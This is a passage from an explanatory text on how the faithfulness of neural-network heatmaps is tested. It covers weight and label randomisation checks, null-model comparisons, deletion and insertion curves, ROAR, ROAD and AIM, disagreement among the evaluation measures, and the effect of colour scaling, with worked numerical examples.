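Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, to give the network somewhere else to store this information, and trained the networks from scratch. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one set of photographs, the score of a program that locates objects from DINOv2's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4. But with OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, the same program's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

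Researchers can even choose where the spots appear. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP network consistently fired strongly on outlier patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero elsewhere. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. When they moved the activations to an added token outside the picture, the attention maps became clean and the network's accuracy stayed at 71.3%. When they deleted the activations instead, accuracy fell by about 20%. The network therefore needs the stored information, but that information can be kept outside the picture.

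The account does not fit every transformer. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2, but found that in the next size down a patch could dominate the attention map without having a high norm. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of other networks. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid from stage to stage, classifying the picture from outlier tokens was less accurate than from ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%), so PVT's outliers do not seem to store global information in the same way. Jiang and colleagues showed which neurons create the outliers, but why training produces them is still unknown.

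### Scrambling the weights and the labels

If a pattern in a heatmap comes from the picture or the architecture, it should remain when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two randomisation tests on this idea.

The first test checks how a heatmap changes when the network's weights are randomized. The researchers computed a heatmap from the trained network, then replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map again for the same image and class. They continued down layer by layer until the whole network was random, comparing each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They applied the test in 17 steps to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures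 of clothes).

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of them correctly. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it was no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If shuffling the diagnoses of a set of CT scans left the heatmaps unchanged, they could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

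Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures. They calculated rank correlation, which shows how similarly two maps rank their pixels, with both the original signed values and the absolute values. For Inception, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two pictures, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

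| Method | After scrambling the weights | After scrambling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

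Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing the weight test too, but notes that its map became a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise. The similarity measures did not always match the verdicts. For Inception, the maps that changed least by SSIM were those from Grad-CAM and the two guided methods, perhaps because two soft blobs on the same coarse grid look similar even when they have little else in common.

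### Why the bird was still visible

One test image showed a junco, a small bird. The integrated gradients map still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of this map and the original remained high. With the signs included, however, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

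A small calculation shows how both can be true. If scrambling changes the gradient for the earlier four-cell image (1, 2, 0, 3) from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, −1, −1), gradient times input changes from (1, 2, 0, 3) to (1, 2, 0, −3). If the colours show absolute values, the two maps are identical and their rank correlation is 1. If the colours show signed values, the rank correlation is −0.2. The absolute values come from the image and stay the same, but the brightest cell now counts against the class instead of for it.

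Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication. They repeated the weight test on an Inception network, using integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between maps from the original and scrambled networks fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third step onwards. They recommend that users compare both versions.

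The same researchers found no lasting outline when they applied integrated gradients to a language model that classifies film reviews. Scrambling changed the maps with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software sums the attributions in the list to get one value per word. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in that sum, and the list has no recognisable outline.

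Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly, disputed the criticism of their method. An earlier, shorter version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random networks give explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues guessed that the early layers dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines what those layers represent. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the maps keep the signs of their values. Under each map, they also printed the sum of its raw values, which approximates the difference between the scores of the image and the black baseline.

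That sum disappears when software scales every map to the same range. The maps (3, 2, 0, 1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.1) have sums of 6 and 0.6, but look the same after scaling. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps this way. They acknowledged that scaling hides the sum but argued that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the numbers from integrated gradients depend on the weights, but a person would have trouble seeing this in the usual unsigned picture. Showing positive and negative values in different colours and printing the sum would make it easier to notice.

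### Does a test result belong to the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that trained and random networks may produce similar maps because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method depends heavily on the model. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show a single object in the centre.

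They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the removal. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify what was added, if anything, and a second to classify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy.

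On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test by producing different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso and baboon example, the map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both objects. The ordinary gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. But they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both pass on suitable tasks.

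Their comparison covers two methods and relies on looking at example maps, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned. It helps less with an ordinary photograph of one centred object. You can't tell from the map alone whether it outlines the object because the network used the object or because the method would have outlined it anyway.

Whether a heatmap method passes the weight-scrambling test depends on the network as well as the task, so a pass on one network doesn't guarantee a pass on another. Padmanabhan and colleagues scrambled the weights of three object detectors and scored the changes in their maps by eye, using 15 sampled detections. On EfficientDet-D0, all four methods they tried scored 7, the highest score observed. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients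 scored 5. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it alters the backward pass only where a network replaces negative sums with zero. EfficientDet-D0 doesn't use that rule, so the method simply computed the ordinary gradient.

### What scrambling leaves in place

Binder and colleagues noticed that the randomisation test and occlusion tests gave opposite rankings. They blurred the hottest areas of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. These last three methods did better in the randomisation test.

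Part of the explanation is that the weight test rewards noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB measures how the two maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and only C₂ remains on top. With variances of 0.05 and a typical C₂ of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009. A low SSIM is supposed to show that the map depends on the model, so a method that ignores the model and prints fresh random numbers gets an almost perfect result. Noisy gradients benefit from the same effect.

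Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake cold both before and after scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer bypassed by a skip connection in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was correct because the network's output had changed little.

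Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues considered two groups of activations, with those in one group at least K times as large as those in the other. They bounded the chance that the small activations contribute more than the large ones under random weights. If K is 10, that chance is at most about 3% when the groups are equally numerous, and at most 25% when there are 100 times as many small activations. The parts of the picture that activate the lower layers most will therefore usually still stand out after the layers above them are randomized.

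Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes the map at all. Among methods that pass, a bigger change does not mean a better method, because it may come from noise or from the map changing even where the network did not.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing many places at once, and without it some places appear to respond by chance.

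*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its example is BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The test used 300 sentences from film reviews to check whether patterns in each layer's activations correlated with a sentence being positive or negative. Colouring every correlation with a p-value below 0.05 produced a heatmap with several coloured cells. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is nothing to find, so about one cell in 20 would pass a valid test by luck.

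Correcting for the number of tests removes such cells, but it doesn't help when a random network contains usable information. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, a probe predicted sentiment from every layer of a trained BERT far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. The words themselves carry a lot of sentiment, and some of that information survives random layers.

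The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The first is estimation error, when the result depends on the random seed, sample or settings, or when nobody has corrected for multiple tests. RISE has this problem if it uses too few masks. The second is misspecification, when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a heatmap with one number per cell cannot show that two cells matter only in combination.

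A third failure, non-identifiability, occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. According to the paper, this is the deepest problem because more data will not help us choose between the explanations. In the paper's example, researchers altered images to change the heatmap almost at will while keeping the network's output the same. Another case is the score max(x₁, x₂) when both cells are 1, since either cell alone is enough to produce the score. Finally, an analyst may measure one thing and make a claim about another, such as reporting that a network uses a fact because a probe can find it.

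As a partial remedy, it proposes testing every explanation against null models, which are similar networks that lack the mechanism in question. The simplest has the same architecture but random weights. Others are made by scrambling a single block of layers, randomly rotating the activations, training on shuffled labels, or stopping training early. Each tests something different. A completely random network shows what the architecture and the input can produce by themselves, while a network with one scrambled block shows whether that block matters.

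The choice of null model can change the conclusion considerably. In an experiment with the small language model Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word at the input explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did only modestly better than random ones, although the difference was statistically clear. Comparing the trained layers with guessing would have attributed to them geographical information that was already in the input.

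To carry out the test, one chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation works, such as the correlation between the heat on each region and the effect of changing that region. One then computes T for the trained network and for B networks drawn at random from the null model. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula counts the trained network as one more draw, so with B random networks p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), even if none of them does as well. That minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

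Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not for many tests at once. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12, a common correction, needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 random networks, however good the explanation is. This is practical for many methods because several of the null models need no retraining. Shuffling labels takes more computation if each shuffle requires training a new network.

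### What a pass leaves unproved

Passing the weight test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, and passing the label test shows that it depends on what the network learned from the labels. A map can pass both and still put the heat in the wrong places. For example, a method could compute the gradient correctly and then flip the map from left to right. For the four-cell model of the previous section, the gradient is (3, 1, 5, 0) and the flipped map is (0, 5, 1, 3). Scrambling changes both maps by the same amount, so the flipped map passes whenever the gradient does, even though it assigns each cell the importance of a different cell.

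Existing methods can pass such tests and still produce misleading heatmaps. Grad-CAM passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted a strip of the image that their network could not use. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray maps also passed a weight test but were little help in spotting false alarms.

The comparison with null models can be stricter, because T can measure whether an explanation works. The flipped map would fail if T were the correlation between the heat and the effects of real changes to the image. But a low p-value only indicates that the trained network's explanation scores better than those of random networks. If random networks never reach a correlation above 0.05, an explanation with a correlation of 0.2 gets the lowest possible p-value and is still a poor guide to the model. If T is the overlap between the heat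 and the outline of a bird, a low p-value is evidence that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

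## Does changing the hot regions change the model's output?

A heatmap can highlight the wrong cells and still pass both randomisation tests, so researchers also check heatmaps by changing the image. They replace the hottest regions, run the model again and record the new score. If the heatmap is faithful, replacing hot regions should change the score more than replacing cold ones.

### Deletion and insertion curves

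Many of these checks follow two procedures from *RISE* (2018). A deletion test replaces the pixels, from hottest to coldest, with a baseline such as black and plots how the probability of the class changes. If the hottest pixels matter most to the model, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from an image without detail, such as a blurred copy, and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a large area under the curve is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an image for which replacing about 4% of the pixels, hottest first, changed the network's answer.

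The four-cell model from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃ + min(x₄, 1), shows how the curves work. For the image (1, 2, 0, 3), the gradient map is (3, 1, 5, 0), so its order is cell 3, 1, 2, 4. The occlusion map is (3, 2, 0, 1), so its order is cell 1, 2, 4, 3. Replacing the cells with 0 one by one gives these scores:

- in the gradient's order: 6, 6, 3, 1, 0
- in occlusion's order: 6, 3, 1, 0, 0

The gradient's curve starts flat because cell 3 is already black. If each step is a quarter of the width and straight lines join the points, the area is 3.25 for the gradient and 1.75 for occlusion, so occlusion does better. Occlusion also does better at insertion from an all-black image, where the area is 2.75 for the gradient and 4.25 for occlusion.

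Some researchers report the area over the curve instead. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for L steps as

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [S(x) − S(x after k replacements)], summed from k = 1 to L

and average it over many images. For the four cells, this is 2.8 for the gradient and 4.0 for occlusion, and higher is better. Researchers can also replace the coldest pixels first, in which case a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible.

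All these measures use only the ranking of the pixels by heat. The maps (3, 2, 0, 1) and (100, 2, 0, 1) get identical results, although the second has almost all its heat on cell 1. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a region twice as hot matters twice as much. The area under the curve is also hard to interpret without a comparison, so a careful test includes a trivial control, a map made without using the model, such as random noise or an edge drawing.

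### Why the score may fall for the wrong reason

A photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. A network may give almost any answer to such an out-of-distribution input, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, even if the removed pixels held no evidence for the class.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images differ from its training data. Their network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these classified 63.53% of such photographs correctly. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held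 most of the information needed, so the original network must have failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested networks on images filled entirely with a baseline. For most of the baselines they tried, the network confidently predicted some class. Covering a region can therefore add evidence for another class as well as remove evidence for the original one.

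### How the baseline picks the winner

The choice of baseline can change which map scores best on a deletion test. The next table adds a third map of the four cells, made by occlusion with a replacement value of 1. Its values are (0, 1, −5, 0), which gives the order 2, 1, 4, 3 if cell 1 goes before cell 4 to break their tie.

| Order taken from | Scores when the test uses 0 | Area | Scores when the test uses 1 | Area |
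|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 6, 11, 11, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Occlusion with 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 10 | 6 |
| Occlusion with 1 | 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 6, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 5.75 |

Each version of occlusion scores best when the test uses the same replacement value as the map. This is close to circular, since the map and the test then measure nearly the same thing.

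Picard and colleagues found that the choice of baseline matters just as much in real networks. They used deletion to test more than 15 attribution methods on a standard convolutional network and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across their experiments they used 11 baselines, including single colours, added noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of their spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one baseline to another, and was just as unstable for a vision transformer.

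They also gave two proofs that the problem exists even for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. The first uses a test that replaces pixels with zero. Deleting pixel i then lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so deleting the pixels with the largest wᵢxᵢ first gives the lowest possible curve. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order, so they are optimal on this test, but the plain gradient generally isn't.

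The second proposition concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. The noise averages 1/2, so pixel i changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever its brightness. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad, which order pixels by wᵢ, are optimal for this test. Their proof has a sign error, because adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. For example, the model 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃ scores 5 at (1, 2, 0). Deleting pixels in the gradient's order gives average scores of 5, 7.5, 9 and 9.5, while the reverse order gives 5, 5.5, 7 and 9.5, which is lower at both intermediate steps. The gradient's order would be optimal if the noise were negative on average. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ when deleted pixels are set to zero but only on wᵢ when noise is added, so no single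 method can be best on both tests.

Rankings from insertion tests changed much less with the baseline in the convolutional network, but these tests relied more on images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this at each step by comparing the network's activations with those for the most similar training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from steps where it was still close. An insertion test therefore mostly measures how quickly adding a few real pixels brings the network's activations closer to those for training images. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more consistent measure, but the result still depended on the baseline.

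A good baseline should remove information and also keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing baselines did both. Those that weakened the network's outputs most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Picard and colleagues instead used an optimisation program to find a baseline image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero. It removed more information than the others while keeping the images closer to the training data. But the program optimises almost the same quantity that they used to measure removal, so part of this success follows from the design. The search may also miss the best image, and each network needs its own baseline.

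### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed training a network on the altered images so that they no longer differ from its training data. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces a given share of the hottest pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the heatmaps mark the important pixels, the new network's accuracy should be low.

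On three large collections of photographs, three popular methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. The experiment required training 1,350 networks to cover 18 kinds of map, five levels of removal, three collections and five repeats.

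ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. If two regions contain the same information and the original network uses only one of them, the new network can still learn from the other after that region is removed. Accuracy then stays high, and a faithful map looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing pixels at several levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

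Their demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which they counted as a false alarm, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. If the fitted model did this, it depended on those 12 features, and the early fall in accuracy correctly reflected that. ROAR correctly showed where the information in the data lay, which may differ from what the model used.

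Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used this difference to prove that ROAR can score an accurate map below one that contains no information about the model. Suppose an image has two random pixels and its label equals pixel 1. If a bad model relies on pixel 2, an accurate map marks pixel 2. ROAR then removes that pixel, and a new network still reads the label from pixel 1 with perfect accuracy. A map that always marks pixel 1, whatever the model relies on, would get a better ROAR score.

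ROAR also gives blurry maps better scores. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a collection of 200 bird species, without using any heatmap. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% accurate when they formed one solid rectangle. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so a network can fill small gaps but not a large hole. The researchers then smoothed real heatmaps, either by blurring them or by replacing each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the model, so neither can add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter improved them in 74 of 81. Smoothness may therefore partly explain why the two variants beat random removal.

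### Filling the hole with something plausible

ROAD (remove and debias) is designed to make the removed regions less conspicuous. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, applied a version of it to images, sounds and brain recordings. Their version replaces each removed value with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and the original network needs no retraining. ROAD's inventors also worried that the shape of a hole could reveal the class. For example, if a map always selects a bird-shaped region, a network can recognise a bird from the outline of the hole.

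Averaging neighbours leaves some of the evidence in place. A striped wing may lose its finest detail but keep its colour and rough shape, so the model's score may stay high even if the wing mattered. ROAD also doesn't remove the preference for smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the heatmaps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with realistic content. Picard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a well-known classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map marks the snow, so the test removes it, but the inpainting model uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with snow again. The score hardly changes, so the faithful map fails the test. If the map marks the dog instead, the inpainting model may replace the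 dog with more snow and strengthen the evidence the classifier uses. Inpainting therefore works best when the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings, but people often use heatmaps to find out whether it does.

### Removing patches from a transformer

A vision transformer allows more direct removal because it processes an image as a set of patches. Attention masking prevents the network from attending to the selected patches, so they don't need to be replaced. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this with three kinds of replacement in a breast MRI classifier. The dataset contained 1,022 single-breast scans labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The transformer classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. This does not invalidate the comparison, since a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, but the best method might differ for a better one.

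The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The table shows the two best class-specific methods and removal in random order. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients of the class score.

| What happened to the patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
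| Replaced with black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Replaced with the scan's lowest brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Replaced with white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Removed by attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black masking, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The black patches were far darker than anything in the test scans, so a few of them probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176, nearly 20 times as large. A researcher who had used only black masking might have concluded that all the heatmaps were worthless.

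The wider gap shows that attention masking distinguishes these maps from random ones better, but it doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is correct. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but the differences for the two leading methods are within the margin of error in every row. Attention masking works only for transformers, and a classifier trained on complete scans may respond oddly to one with most of its patches missing.

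Class-agnostic maps, such as attention rollout, are at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the probability of one class, so the researchers also averaged each gradient-based map, which is normally class-specific, over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, and gradient attention rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Plain attention rollout had an area of 0.413. Much of the gradient-based methods' advantage may therefore come from being class-specific. But the averaged versions also used the absolute values of the gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class.

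### Replacing regions with adversarial values

AIM (adversarial information masking) replaces hot regions with values designed to mislead the network. Hsieh and colleagues first make an adversarial copy of the input, in which many small changes together push the network towards a wrong answer. They find these changes by following the gradient of the network's error for ten steps, keeping every change within a fixed limit chosen so that the full copy reduces accuracy to about chance. They then paste values from the copy into the original, once starting with the hottest features and once with the coldest, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves.

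A random map should have no gap on average, because its "hot" and "cold" features are equally arbitrary. AIM generally came closer to a zero gap than ROAD-style averaging or replacement with zeros. Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the attribution methods twice, once with the hottest features first and once with the coldest first, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. AIM had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for averaging and 8 for zeros. For images alone, AIM led in 5 of 9 combinations and averaging in 4. They point out that agreement doesn't guarantee a fair test, since averaging can produce consistent rankings just by leaving evidence in place.

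Adversarial replacement also measures something different from deletion. In the four-cell model, suppose each cell may change by at most 0.1. The adversarial copy makes cells 1, 2 and 3 darker by 0.1 each, which lowers the score by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and changes to cell 4 have no effect. If the software allows values below black, the scores are:

- in the gradient's order: 6, 5.5, 5.2, 5.1, 5.1
- in occlusion's order: 6, 5.7, 5.6, 5.6, 5.1

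Here the gradient scores better, the opposite of the result with zeros. AIM favours maps of where small changes would affect the score, while deletion to black favours maps of what each cell adds compared with black. The experiments fit this pattern. AIM selected a version of the gradient or SmoothGrad in all five sound and brain-recording settings, while replacement with zeros selected integrated gradients in three of them. For sound spectrograms, AIM ranked the methods selected by the other two tests among the worst. Both results may be right, but a reader needs to know what each test measures. Hsieh and colleagues suggest checking AIM on artificial data where the relevant features are known.

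### Whether the tests agree with one another

If all these tests measured faithfulness, they should rank heatmaps in roughly the same order. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with a small convolutional network with 86% test accuracy. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, replacing up to 100 pixels with the average colour or random colours.

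Changing the order in which pixels were removed reversed the ranking of the methods. When the hottest pixels went first, gradient times input and a version of Shapley values did best. When the coldest went first, the edge detector and a method related to LRP did best, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network at all. An edge drawing is cold on plain areas like the sky, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

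The tests were also unreliable for single images. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistent the ranking of methods is from image to image, where 1 means the ranking is always the same and 0 means it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. That maximum fell to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector, whose rank was more predictable. A method that scores best on average over 10,000 images may therefore give a poor map for a particular image.

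Tomsett and colleagues also found that the areas over the curve from the two tests, one changing the hottest pixels first and the other the coldest, were positively correlated across images, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. If both tests measured the quality of the map, the correlation should be negative, because a good map should have a large area in the first test and a small one in the second. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence easily on some images whichever pixels change, so both areas partly measure how fragile the prediction is. They studied one small network and present their results as a warning, not a general law.

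Later work with more models also found that measures disagree. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 measures, including measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity, to 17 attribution methods. They tested whether the measures agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases on images. For three methods based on Shapley values or averages over many baselines, they did so in a large majority. No architecture or dataset was mainly responsible for the disagreement. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting how much they differ. This protects against one unusual measure, but not against a bias that many measures share, such as the effect of blank pixels.

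*DocXEval* (2026), which tested models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness measures but none between those and two others. The two others also failed to distinguish the explanation methods reliably, so noise may explain their lack of agreement. Pooling results across datasets and models can also make measures appear to agree less. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a simple predictor and tests how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. This measure's correlation with infidelity, an established measure of how well a map predicts changes in the score, was only 0.12 in the pooled results. It was 0.43 when the comparison covered only methods applied to the same model and data, which is the choice a user faces.

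Two reasonable tests can contradict each other even without noise or strange inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for several common measures. One of them, sufficiency, keeps only the selected features and counts a small fall in the score as better. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the selected features and counts a large fall as better. Suppose the score is max(x₁, x₂) + x₃/2 and all three cells equal 1, so the score is 1.5. Keeping only cell 1 gives 1, and keeping only cell 3 gives 0.5, so cell 1 ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing cell 1 leaves the score at 1.5 because cell 2 still equals 1, while removing cell 3 lowers it to 1, so cell 3 ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

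Both answers are correct, since cell 1 supports the score better on its own and removing cell 3 lowers the score more. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness does not determine what the map is meant to show about the model, which input changes are relevant to that, or how to combine the results. They want evaluators to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation.

Choosing what to replace a hot region with is often easier when the question is specific. DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between X-rays, so they did not need a universal baseline. Their swaps of random patches showed how much of the change in output could come from the editing itself.

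## When does the contrast between hot and cold regions carry information?

Deletion and insertion tests use only a heatmap's ranking of the regions. A person who sees a red area next to a blue one, however, tends to assume that the red area matters much more. Before trusting that impression, the viewer needs to know how the software turned the numbers into colours.

### How scaling creates contrast

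Software commonly rescales each map before colouring it, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling turns both (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5025, 0.505, 0.51) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1), so the two maps look identical. Yet the hottest cell has twice the value of the next one in the first map, and is only 2% above the coldest in the second. Unless a map is flat, this scaling always gives it a cell in the hottest colour, even if the differences are rounding errors.

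The problem is worst for images that don't contain what the map is meant to find. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested maps of where a network detects a chosen concept, here an artificial tag, using 200 images with the tag and 200 images of the same class without it. Scaling each map to its own range looked competitive on the tagged images but substantially increased the heat on the untagged ones.

The remedy is to use one scale for a whole set of images. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) explained networks that detect damaged barley grains. They point out that values from one method should be comparable across images, but that scaling each map separately gives every image's maximum the same shade, so they divide all the maps by the same number. With a shared maximum of 1, the second map in the example would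 be an almost uniform middle shade.

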